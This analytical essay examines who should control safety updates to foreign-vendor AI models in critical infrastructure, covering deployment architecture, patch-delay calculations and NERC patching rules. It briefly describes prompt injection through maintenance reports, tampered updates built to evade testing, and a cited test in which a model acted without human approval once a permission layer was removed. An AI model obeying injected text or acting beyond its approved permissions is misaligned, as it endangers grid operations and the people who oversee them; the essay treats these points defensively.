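# Who should control safety updates to AI deployed in another country's critical systems

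## What a safety update changes and who can make it

A safety update is a change to an AI system already in service, meant to remove a vulnerability or a dangerous behaviour. Such fixes are routine for most software, but they carry more risk when the system advises the control room of a power grid and the company issuing the fix answers to another country's law. Anyone who can replace a faulty model overnight can also replace, degrade or switch off a sound one. A country that refuses this access prevents such interference but also leaves the fault uncorrected.

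Four parties have a stake in the arrangement. The vendor develops the AI model and supplies new versions. The operator, such as a grid company or a hospital trust, runs the critical system day to day. A system is critical if its failure endangers life or essential services. The buyer state is the country where the system is located, and the home state is the country whose law binds the vendor. Most countries are buyers. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes a market in which large private American companies dominate both the infrastructure and the general-purpose models that other products build on.

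The home state is easy to overlook because it signs no contract with the operator. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns operators that a foreign company may have to obey directions from its own government that conflict with the customer's interests. Similarly, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), an Idaho National Laboratory study of electricity transmission and distribution, lists dependence on foreign models, chips and firmware among the risks to US utilities.

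"The vendor" can also be several companies. Some large utilities build their own AI tools, as Stewart and colleagues explain, while smaller ones often buy a product with a model already inside it and lack the bargaining power to have it changed. That product may depend on an integrator, which may in turn depend on a model developer that has no contract with the utility. According to CISA, some industrial devices now come with AI built in and need an internet connection to work. An operator can therefore depend on a vendor whose name it does not know.

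### The grid example

In a hypothetical case, a national grid operator uses a foreign vendor's model to produce 10,000 recommendations a day, or about seven a minute around the clock. They cover switching (which lines and transformers to connect or disconnect) and dispatch (which power stations should generate how much). If an update introduces an error into one recommendation in a thousand, the control room receives ten bad recommendations a day.

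Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe a similar scenario in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's assistant to sort incidents, plan maintenance and support decisions. An attacker tampers with something upstream, perhaps a document the assistant consults or a model update, and the assistant then recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. A tired operator with little time accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. Other tools reuse the same wrong information and the staff take longer to find the cause, though no single component need have failed in an obvious way.

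### Where critical systems use AI now

The example goes somewhat beyond documented practice. Thapa and colleagues find that general-purpose AI is increasingly present in energy, water, communications, transport, health care and finance, but note that public evidence is uneven across sectors. Electricity is comparatively well documented, and most of the AI used there makes forecasts or advises people.

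CISA sorts uses of AI by their distance from the physical equipment. Operators typically use predictive models close to the equipment, at the levels from sensors and controllers up to site-wide supervision. These models learn from past measurements to forecast a value or flag an anomaly. Large language models, which take in and produce text, typically run further away, in the business network, and often work on data exported from the plant.

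Much of this is advice to human staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes machine learning as decision support that can give the Texas grid operator's control-room staff recommendations in real time. Stewart and colleagues report that California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that reads outage reports, matches them with weather and equipment data and summarises the likely effect on the grid. People still schedule the outages. Engineers in the centre that runs Southern California Edison's communications network ask a chatbot about devices and fault tickets. Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) highlights the use of AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs.

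Savings and government funding are bringing AI closer to power grid operations. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports that the two US power companies cite savings of $20 million from dispatch optimization and up to $100,000 an hour from forecasting. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson (2026) in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*. A New York audit of AI at utilities cited "growing dependency" as a risk, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

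Direct control is rarer, but some industrial controllers run small predictive models that balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe condition. Stewart and colleagues describe a system at Entergy Louisiana that uses smart meter data to predict trouble and reroute power automatically. It has reportedly prevented 536 outages and spared customers more than 48,000 minutes without electricity, though these figures don't come from a controlled comparison. The same researchers want a human to supervise AI control of transmission breakers, which are far more consequential. CISA says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, and it urges caution with any AI that acts directly, because trouble can escalate before staff notice.

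The line between advice and control is less firm in practice than on paper. One person checking every recommendation in the grid example would have under nine seconds for each. The operator could assign more people or let staff approve routine actions in batches, but batch approval soon becomes a habit. An update to the "advisory" model then affects the grid almost as directly as an update to a controller would. Anyone classifying such a system should check how often staff reject its advice, and how long they spend reviewing it, before relying on the word "advisory" in the contract.

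### The parts of a deployed system

A deployed model is one part of a larger system, and a vendor or operator can change each part separately. At the grid operator, for example, a control engineer asks which line to switch out so that a crew can repair a transformer. An input filter screens the question and attached data for forbidden or suspicious content. The serving software, which runs the model and handles traffic to and from it, then adds the system instructions, a standing text that sets out the model's role and limits. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, determine how it responds to the combined text. An output filter checks the response. If the response calls for a tool, such as a power-flow calculation or a message to the switching desk, the tool permissions control whether the call goes through. All of this runs on machines with their own chips, operating systems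 and firmware.

Thapa and colleagues draw the boundary wider still, to include training data, the documents a model retrieves and the update channels. A corrupted engineering manual can lead to a bad recommendation even if nobody has changed the model.

Who can change each part depends mainly on where the model runs. In a hosted deployment, the model runs on computers that the vendor or its cloud partner controls, and the operator reaches it over a network. In a local deployment, the weights are stored on computers that the operator or the buyer state controls.

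| Part | Who can change it in a hosted deployment | Who can change it in a local deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor | The operator installs or refuses a version; the vendor normally makes it, though an operator with the right licence, skills and hardware can retrain the model itself |
| System instructions | The vendor for its own text; the operator for any text it adds | The operator |
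| Input and output filters | The vendor for filters on its machines; the operator for filters on its own side of the connection | The operator |
| Tool permissions | The operator, if the software that carries out the calls runs on its network; otherwise the vendor | The operator |
| Serving software | The vendor or its cloud partner | The operator, using releases from the vendor or an open-source project |
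| Machines beneath | The vendor or its cloud partner | The operator, using firmware from the equipment makers |

The right-hand column assumes that the operator holds the administrator passwords. If the vendor maintains the local machines remotely, many of the column's entries would be closer to those for the hosted case.

The same product can run locally or in the cloud. EPRI (2026), the research institute of the US power industry, offers an assistant that answers questions about grid alarms. A utility can run it without an internet connection on its own server, or even a laptop, using a model whose weights anyone may download. The utility can also run the assistant in a private cloud that sends queries to a leading commercial model. Choi's *Control Room of the Future AI Meets Digital Twin* presents a US national laboratory's alarm tool that runs its model on the premises.

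Some arrangements fall between hosted and local deployment. In the hybrid that Stewart and colleagues describe, the utility keeps its data on its own systems and calls a model in the cloud. This protects the data, but the vendor can still change the weights, so when it comes to controlling updates, a hybrid is a hosted deployment. A private cloud could count as either, depending on who administers it. Stewart and colleagues match the public cloud to low-consequence uses, the hybrid to moderate ones, and local machines or field devices to more serious ones. A utility that runs the model locally must buy and maintain the hardware. Expanding is also slower and more expensive, and cloud customers get new capabilities first.

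Local control also gives an operator more power to decide what is installed than to repair it. An operator can hold the only running copy of a model and still be unable to correct it. Singh and Sengupta argue that even a model a country builds and initially controls can take on foreign dependencies through continual updates and links to outside services, and that its behaviour can drift from what its owners intended. They see sovereignty over AI as continuing work for institutions that can audit and adapt models, which few buyers have today.

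Tool permissions deserve more attention because an operator can control them even when the vendor hosts everything else. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, tested this design on a computer replica of the Greek transmission network. Their language model could only choose from a list of approved analysis tools. A separate layer of ordinary software checked each call and held back any action with outside effects until a human approved it. The layer's rules never failed in 1,416 runs with four models, including some runs under deliberate attack. When the researchers removed the layer, the same model went ahead without approval in all 45 runs that should have required it. The designers ran the test themselves, on a replica, and it cannot show whether tired staff would approve actions wisely. It does show that the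 permission layer can stay in place while someone else replaces the model, although the quality of the answers varied between models.

### Five different events

The word "update" covers changes with quite different consequences. A security patch closes a hole that an attacker could use, usually in the serving software, the operating system or the firmware. If it works properly, it leaves the grid operator's 10,000 daily recommendations unchanged. A behavioural fix is meant to change recommendations, for example when the model has begun to suggest re-energising lines while repair crews are still working on them. The vendor can add a sentence to the system instructions, block such suggestions with a filter, withdraw a permission or train new weights. These remedies differ in scope and speed.

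Some faults are both security and behavioural problems. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model will read, such as a maintenance report, and the model follows them. This is a security vulnerability, but there may be no faulty code to correct, and the remedy is at least partly a change to the model's behaviour. A contract that allows security patches automatically but requires approval for behavioural fixes therefore has to specify which rule applies to these faults.

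A rollback returns a system to an earlier version. It is the natural response to a bad update, but it also restores any flaws the update had fixed. It works only if the earlier version is still available. An operator that runs the system locally can keep a copy on its own disks, but a customer of a hosted service needs the vendor to keep the old version running.

A version is retired when the vendor stops serving or supporting it, often for reasons of cost unrelated to any fault. A hosted customer must then move to another version by the vendor's deadline, and gets a full change of behaviour it never asked for. A local copy keeps working but gets no more fixes. Version freezing means keeping one approved version until the buyer accepts another. A local operator can do this itself, at least technically, while a hosted customer depends on the vendor's promise.

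A shutdown stops the model altogether. The vendor of a hosted model can shut it down by closing the operator's account, and the operator can stop using the service at any time. A vendor can shut down a local copy only if it has built in a way to do so, such as a licence check that must reach its servers. The harm from a shutdown depends on what the model was doing. Stewart and colleagues think a utility that loses its fault-finding tool can probably locate faults by hand, but one that loses its outage-management system may leave customers without power for longer.

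### Why new weights are not like a patch

When engineers patch ordinary software, they change identifiable lines of code. A reviewer can compare the old and new lines, work out which functions depend on them, and concentrate the tests there. Patches can still break things unexpectedly, but engineers can usually trace the fault to the change.

Training offers no such list of changed lines. In its simplest form it adjusts the weights in many small steps, each of the form

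θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for all the weights together, L measures how far the model's responses to a set of training examples fall short of the desired ones, ∇L gives the direction in which that shortfall grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. The examples in L may concern only repair crews and re-energised lines. The step, however, can move almost every weight, and the model uses largely the same weights for everything else it does. A correction about repair crews may therefore also alter how the model ranks power stations during a storm. Some cheaper methods leave the old weights alone and train a small add-on, but the add-on usually takes part in every later computation, so the same caution applies.

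Comparing the model files from before and after an update helps little, because it produces a very long list of slightly changed numbers without showing what any of them means for the grid. Researchers are developing tools to explain a model's individual outputs, but CISA considers it an open question whether these would be adequate in industrial settings. The buyer learns what an update has done mainly by testing a sample of the model's behaviour.

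It is hard to tell how an update has changed an AI system's behaviour. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can get different answers at different times. Stewart and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to test an AI system for safe use on a grid under all conditions. Records are often poor as well, and an expert told Wilden that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what action it had taken and why. Without that information, an operator cannot compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. Even if the weights stay the same, a model trained on last year's conditions can become less accurate because the grid itself changes.

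Other parts of the system are easier to inspect. Tool permissions and simple filters are ordinary software with bounded effects, though some filters are themselves trained models. System instructions fall in between. Anyone can read a new instruction, but its effect depends on how the model responds to it, and it may change answers to unrelated questions.

These parts are also much quicker to change. An operator that controls the permissions can withdraw the model's access to the switching desk within minutes, and adding a filter that blocks every suggestion about one substation takes little longer. Retraining usually takes days or weeks, because the vendor has to collect cases of the failure, train on them, check the result for new faults and deliver it. An emergency therefore tends to call for a crude restriction at once and new weights later. The restriction blocks good recommendations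 along with bad ones and sends the work back to people who may be out of practice. But an operator that holds the permissions can impose it without asking the vendor, which allows more time for the new weights.

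## How long an update may wait

An operator that has restricted a faulty model still has to decide when to install the vendor's fix. Each day of testing lowers the chance that the fix will cause an outage, but also gives attackers another day to exploit the original flaw. The vendor may want the fix installed immediately, while the buyer may prefer to wait.

### The vendor's case for speed

A vendor can see attacks on all its customers, which no single customer can do. If a hospital suffers a prompt injection on Monday, the vendor of a hosted model may notice the same day and protect a grid operator before the attacker gets there. This advantage largely depends on hosting, because a vendor learns little about a local deployment unless the operator sends it records. Even with a hosted model, the vendor could pass on a warning and let the operator decide when to act.

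But warnings also help attackers. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents could find a flaw before the public patch came out, once he knew roughly what it concerned. The patch itself reveals more. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that analyses patches and turns them into working attacks. A vendor that briefs thirty governments a week early therefore risks helping attackers, and an operator that waits to install the update may be in more danger after the release than before it. These risks are the vendor's best argument against delay, because they apply to local deployments too.

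Vendors also claim to know about flaws first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied Project Glasswing, in which the AI developer Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to a model that is good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese technology firms without access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they took no longer to fix them. But attackers often find the most important flaws before the vendor discloses them. Of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers are known to have used, 57% were already under attack on the day of publication. Mosk also cites research showing that such a flaw stays unpatched for a median of nine days after someone detects the attack. A contract that gives the operator two days to install a fix, but sets the vendor no deadline for producing one, may be limiting the shorter of the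 two delays.

The vendor can also argue that delay harms people outside the contract. Attackers use large networks of badly maintained routers and cameras to attack others, while the devices' owners may hardly notice. An operator that counts only its own losses will patch later than its neighbours would like. But a botched update harms outsiders too. A hospital loses power whether an attacker or a faulty dispatch model caused the blackout, and the foreign vendor doesn't answer to its patients. Harm to third parties is a good reason to let somebody overrule a slow operator, but the buyer state's own regulator seems better suited to that role than the vendor, at least for harm inside its borders.

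### The buyer's case for control

The public and the regulator blame the grid operator for an outage, whoever wrote the update. The buyer's first argument is that the operator should therefore choose when to take the risk. But the operator also answers for break-ins, and it is less likely to be blamed for delaying an update than for installing one. When an outage follows an update on the same afternoon, the update is the obvious cause, while a break-in three weeks after a postponed update looks more like bad luck or the attacker's fault. An operator with full control may thus wait longer than its own interests justify.

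Local knowledge is a stronger reason to let the operator delay an update. The operator knows that a storm is due on Thursday, that two lines are out for repair, or that an old substation controller behaves oddly after a restart. The vendor doesn't know these things unless someone tells it. But an operator who knows the grid may not know the model, and the argument depends on the operator using the delay to test the update. In *'A failure of implementation'* (2026), Forlini quotes Cliff Steinhauer of the US National Cybersecurity Alliance describing staff who "don't always have time to fully test every update". Their workload is likely to grow, as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent fixes, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. If nobody looks at an update during a ten-day delay, the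 operator gains very little, though it may learn what happened to customers who installed the update sooner.

The buyer's remaining argument is that the update channel also gives power to anyone who can compel the vendor or steal its credentials. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how an American export order in June 2026 led a developer to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide, cutting off users in allied countries without warning. This was a withdrawal rather than a hostile update, but it shows that a home state will act through a vendor at short notice.

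Control over installation protects the buyer from only part of this danger. It lets an operator refuse a suspicious update, but it does not help if a vendor under orders stops sending fixes. It also does little for a customer whose system the vendor hosts. And an operator that distrusts every update from one foreign country will remain vulnerable for longer to attackers from all the others.

### How fast attackers move

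Published figures show an alarming fall in the time attackers take to exploit a flaw. Google's analysts put the average at 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. For 2025, Kutscher (2026) estimates minus seven days in *M-Trends 2026*, meaning that on average attackers struck a week before the patch existed. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) includes a series in which the mean drops from 2.3 years for flaws published in 2018 to about three hours for those published in early 2026.

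These series measure different things. The last one measures the time until exploit code becomes public, which may be long before an attack or may never lead to one. Its newest group was at most six months old when measured, so it could not yet include any flaw that takes a year to exploit.

*Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) shows how much the measured gap between a flaw's exploitation and its patch depends on how exploitation is dated. The researchers, at Luxembourg's computer incident centre, traced the source of the date for each of 3,756 exploited flaws. For 2,401 of them, the "exploitation date" was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates were actually those on which exploit code was published. Correcting that error cut the median gap between exploitation and a later patch from 39.5 days to 10.6. After further corrections,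 only 59 flaws clearly had a patch dated after the first evidence of exploitation, and the median gap was 7.6 days.

All these averages also cover only flaws that attackers did use, but an operator with a new update needs to know how likely attackers are to use a flaw at all. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited 1.8% of the Glasswing firms' flaws and 0.6% of the Chinese firms' within 90 days of publication. Spread evenly, that is about 0.02% and 0.007% a day. Leaving out the flaws that were already under attack at publication lowers the Glasswing figure to roughly 0.005% a day. These are chances of a detected attack somewhere in the world, so the chance for one operator is normally lower, though a national grid is a more tempting target than most.

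*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a much-repeated statistic from CrowdStrike, an American security company, which found that attackers had exploited 91% of flaws with public demonstration code within 48 hours. In Mosk's largest group of firms, 4.75% of flaws had public exploit code, and attackers used 1.49% of all flaws. Even if every flaw they used had public code, they would have used less than a third of the flaws with such code. CrowdStrike's figure presumably covers only flaws that attackers had already started using.

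There is good evidence that the danger from cyberattacks rose in the autumn of 2026. Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reports that at the start of November British officials had seen a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching rise in exploitation. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness but worked faster and more cheaply, with tools that are still easy to detect. The NCSC thought that good basic practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

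*The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by an investment firm, describes an operator who used a few hundred AI agents to attack a print-management product at the end of August. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 victims in 48 countries. A customer that tested every patch for a week before installing it would have been unprotected throughout the first attacks. Advice has changed accordingly, and on 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to expose less to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

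### Updates that caused outages

The best-known case of a harmful urgent update also comes from CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its customers' Windows machines a small configuration file for recognising a new attack technique. CrowdStrike's root-cause analysis, published that August, found that the new file called for 21 input values, but the software already on the machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read outside its own block of memory, and Windows crashed. An automated checker should have caught the problem, but its design wrongly relied on all 21 values being there.

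CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected about 8.5 million machines, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Many of the machines would not restart properly until someone deleted the file by hand.

Cautious customers could not avoid this. CrowdStrike let them stay one or two versions behind on the main software, but it sent rapid configuration files to everyone at once. The company now releases these files in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. AI contracts could easily repeat the mistake by giving the grid operator the right to approve new model weights while letting the vendor change filters and system instructions freely. A faulty change to those filters or instructions could then reach the operator without its approval.

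The outages of November 2026 are harder to interpret. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. The NSA outage is the clearest case of haste. One of the agency's classified networks went down on 17 November during what it called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching after serious flaws were found in PHP, a language that runs many websites. He said some systems did not come back up.

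The evidence is weaker for the banks. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches had caused their outages too, but JPMorgan mentioned only a software bug. Former security officials have warned more generally that pressure to patch quickly can raise the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

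Haste doesn't explain Microsoft's outage. The company blamed it partly on a "latent defect" in a network fix that it had begun to install over the summer. A buyer who tested that fix for two weeks, or even two months, might well have approved it. CrowdStrike's file, by contrast, would have crashed almost any test machine within minutes.

### Calculating a delay

A simple calculation makes the disagreement more precise. Let h be the chance on any day that an attacker exploits the flaw at this operator, and L the resulting loss. Waiting d days then costs h × L × d on average. Let p be the chance that the update is bad and B the damage if the operator installs it untested. If every two days of testing halve the remaining risk, a bad update costs p × B × 2^(−d/2) on average. The total is

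C(d) = h L d + p B 2^(−d/2)

One more day of waiting always adds hL. It saves a lot at first and less later, because testing finds the obvious faults early. The cheapest moment to install is when the saving has fallen to the level of the cost, which gives

d* = 2 log₂( p B ln 2 / (2 h L) )

or zero if that number is negative. For the grid operator, take L = 50 million, p = 2% and B = 100 million, in any currency. All of these figures are illustrative. The best delay is then about 12 days if h is 0.02%, 5.6 days if h is 0.2%, and nothing at all if h is 5%. The changeover to immediate installation comes at about 1.4% a day. The table shows the average total cost in millions.

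| Days before installing | h = 0.02% a day | h = 0.2% a day | h = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.20 | 6.00 |
| 6 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 15.25 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 1.23 | 30.03 |

(Multiplying h by d overstates the risk when both are large. Twelve days at 5% a day give a 46% chance of an attack and not 60%. Immediate installation is still the cheapest choice in that column.)

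The exact day matters little. In the middle column, any delay between four and eight days costs less than 10% more than the best one. Misjudging h costs far more. An operator that mistakes a 5% flaw for a 0.02% flaw, and so waits 12 days, faces an average cost of 30 million when it could have been 2 million. So a vendor and a buyer negotiating over "five days or seven" would do better to agree on what evidence moves a flaw from one column to another.

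Severity scores are a poor guide to how long an update may wait. In the data behind *Certifying Ghosts*, the median time to exploitation is now between three and 11 days in every severity band. Attacks on similar operators, or working exploit code for the exact product in use, are better reasons to hurry. For an ordinary flaw with no reports of either, Mosk's averages suggest that the first column is about right, or even too high.

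Updates rarely fix only one flaw, however. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that large technology providers now fix hundreds in a single update. If 200 flaws each carry a risk of 0.005% a day, together they carry about 1% a day, and the best delay falls to just under a day. The 1% probably overstates the danger to one operator, because the 0.005% includes attacks anywhere. But the combined risk is still a reason to ask vendors to ship the few urgent fixes separately, so that the operator can install them quickly and take longer to test the rest.

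The formula also works for behavioural fixes, but h is then the daily chance that the fault causes serious damage without an attacker. Suppose a fault produces ten bad recommendations a day, staff wrongly accept one in a hundred of them, and one in fifty of those accepted does serious damage. Then h is 10 × 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The operator can estimate the first two numbers from its own logs and drills, which it can't do for most attacks.

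### What the calculation leaves out

The most serious omission is harm to outsiders. If a successful attack on the grid operator would cost other people 150 million on top of its own 50 million, the best delay at h = 0.2% falls from 5.6 days to 1.6. An operator that counts only its own losses would wait four days too long. But B is also too small if a bad update would black out homes and hospitals. The best delay depends only on the ratio of the two losses, so if both are four times as large, it is 5.6 days again. Outside harm therefore justifies a shorter delay only where attacks spread further than bad updates do. That is plausible when attackers can use one operator's machines to reach others, but less plausible when every customer installs the same update in the same hour.

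The best delay also depends heavily on the assumption about testing. If half the risk in an update comes from defects like Microsoft's, which no test of reasonable length would find, the best delay becomes two days shorter wherever it was longer than that. Faults like CrowdStrike's have the opposite effect. If testing halves the risk every hour, the best delay is almost four hours even when h is 5% a day, and the average cost falls from 2 million to about 0.5 million. "Install at once" should therefore nearly always mean "install on a few machines at once". Electricity rules may set outer limits on patching, but a few hours of testing fit easily within them, and an agreement on emergency rights can also reserve time for that testing.

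The operator can also reduce the risk before it installs the update. Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec argues that organisations must look beyond patching and assume that attackers will get in (Coker, 2026, *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era*). If withdrawing the model's access to the switching desk cuts the grid operator's daily risk from 5% to 0.5%, the best delay rises from zero to about three days.

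Finally, p is the chance of an accident. Past updates may give a rough value for it, but not for the chance that a government or an intruder has deliberately altered this one. Someone who plants a harmful change will try to hide it from tests, perhaps by having it activate only on a particular date or at a particular substation. More days of the same tests would then reduce the risk very little.

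## How industrial plants install updates

Long before they used AI, power companies had to weigh the risk of installing a bad patch against the risk of leaving a flaw unpatched. In North America, the mandatory Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards govern how they do this. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the standards, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States, and regional bodies audit the companies.

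Plant owners in other countries and industries can follow the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2015), usually cited as IEC 62443-2-3. This technical report makes separate recommendations to plant owners and their suppliers, and defines a common format for information about patches. The report is only advice unless a regulator or contract makes it binding. Standards Australia's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2025) reproduces it unchanged.

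Three CIP standards matter most for updates. NERC's *CIP-007-6* covers patching, CIP-010-4 covers changes to a system's configuration, and CIP-005-7 covers outside connections, including those of vendors. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved successors to all three, mainly so that utilities can run many virtual computers on shared hardware. The new versions take effect on 1 July 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026), a regional body's bulletin. IESO's *Standards/Directories Enforcement Dates* (2026), the Ontario grid operator's list, gives the same date. US utilities may switch earlier, on one of three dates, the first around the end of 2026. The older versions still apply to everyone else.

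### Why plants patch more slowly than offices

A grid control system runs day and night, while an office can restart its computers overnight to install updates. A failed patch in an office usually means losing a morning's work, but a grid controller that malfunctions after a patch can black out a city or energise a line while a crew is working on it. NERC warns that patches can themselves make a system less reliable.

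Plants also run certified configurations, in which the control system's vendor has tested its software with particular versions of the operating system and database. If a plant installs an operating-system patch before the control vendor has approved it, the control software may stop working.

Even an approved patch has to wait for a maintenance window, a planned period when the equipment is off or a backup can take over. Windows may be months apart, and operators cancel them at short notice. NERC notes that operators may postpone or refuse changes when demand is high or bad weather is expected.

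Plants also keep controllers for decades, and some controllers cannot accept updates or were made by companies that no longer exist. FERC introduced exceptions for this equipment in 2008 so that the first CIP standards would not force utilities to scrap it early.

These constraints slow patching. *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices exposed to the internet. Fewer than 30% moved to a patched version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. The figure is old, and owners who leave a controller open to the internet are probably less careful than a national grid operator. But those devices also needed the patch most urgently. Compliance records don't show how quickly better-run companies patch, because a utility can comply with CIP-007 without installing the patch.

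### One patch from notice to fallback

Suppose an operating-system maker publishes a patch on 1 March. It closes a hole in the remote-login service on the servers that run the grid operator's control-room software. (The case and its dates are invented, but the deadlines are those of CIP-007-6.)

The operator must keep a list of the sources it monitors for patches. NERC lets it name the control-system vendor as the source, because that vendor may have to certify the patch first. The choice of source determines when the time limit begins. If a patch is released on 1 March and certification takes three weeks, the operator's time limit begins on 22 March, although attackers have been able to study the patch since its release.

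The next step is the applicability check, in which the operator reviews the patches released since its last check and decides which apply to its systems. It does this at least once every 35 days. If its servers didn't have the remote-login service, the operator would record that reason and be finished. Here the servers do have the service, and the operator must establish this by 26 April.

The operator then has another 35 days, until 31 May, to install the patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk, or add the flaw to an existing plan. By then the patch has been public for 91 days. The rule allows an operator to move much faster and finish in a week.

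Operators test a patch before installing it. For the most important systems, CIP-010 requires them to try it on equipment that resembles the real configuration, or on the live system in a way that limits harm. They must also record how the test environment differs from the real one, which is useful if a patch passes the test but fails in service. For AI systems, CISA recommends starting with simple, fast tests and moving on to realistic ones, including tests that connect real hardware to a simulated plant.

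The operator must also check where the file came from. According to Barragan's *Supply Chain Considerations*, CIP-010-4 requires utilities to verify the source's identity and the software's integrity before they change operating systems, firmware, applications or patches. In practice, the operator checks the supplier's digital signature, or computes a short fingerprint of the file and compares it with one the supplier has published. A careful operator does this before the file reaches the test bench. The duty applies only if the supplier offers a way to check, and a harmful update signed by the supplier will pass the check.

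This is awkward for regulators because a patch can either prevent a supply-chain attack or deliver one. Texas RE's *Security Patch Management* presents prompt patching as a defence against such attacks, while Barragan names the insertion of malicious software as a main reason supply chains are an audit priority in 2026.

Operators wait for a suitable time to install an update. A control room normally has a standby set of servers, so the operator can patch the standby set on a mild night, watch it for a day, switch over to it, and then patch the main set. If the new version fails, staff switch back or restore the backup they made earlier. If both sets fail, staff use simpler automation or telephone substations. After installation, the operator checks that its security controls still work and has 30 days to update its record of the configuration.

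### When the patch has to wait

Our operator may decide in May that it can't spare the servers until autumn, and CIP-007 permits this. The operator's plan must include a timeframe, but NERC sets no maximum and accepts an event in place of a date, such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration". The company's senior manager for CIP, or a delegate, must approve any extension, so at least one identifiable person is accountable for the delay.

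In the meantime, the operator relies on compensating measures, which make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. The operator can isolate the server, filter the traffic that reaches it, or turn off the remote-login service. If one measure covers several flaws, NERC lets the operator count it against all of them. Similarly, if removing malicious code from an infected machine would endanger the system's availability, NERC lets the operator leave the code in place for a while, watch it closely and stop it from communicating.

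Most of these measures have an equivalent for an AI model.

| Measure in a plant | Equivalent for the grid operator's model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the device | Stop the model from reading outside documents, such as contractors' reports | Faults in the weights remain, and the model knows less |
| Filter the traffic | Block questions or answers about one substation | The filter misses an unusual wording |
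| Turn off a service | Withdraw one tool permission | Staff carry out the bad advice by hand |
| Switch to manual control | Limit the model to advice, or turn it off | Staff approve by habit, or can't keep up |

Thapa and colleagues recommend building limits in from the start through "bounded deployment", in which a model has narrow permissions, uses tools only through an intermediary and needs human approval, and the earlier state can be restored. An operator without these limits will have to design them during an emergency.

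Compensating measures for AI require more labour than a firewall rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 300 of the 10,000 daily recommendations concern re-energising lines, and an engineer needs ten minutes to work one out by hand. Withdrawing the model from that task would add 50 hours of work a day, or more than six eight-hour shifts. An operator that includes this measure in its plan needs to know who will cover those shifts.

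The rules also have a gap that matters more for AI than for ordinary software. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2023) points out that the patching requirement covers only flaws for which somebody has released a security patch. If a model began to recommend dangerous switching, no deadline would apply until a patch was released, and the eventual fix might not count as a security patch. An AI agreement should therefore set a deadline that runs from when the vendor or the operator first learns of the fault.

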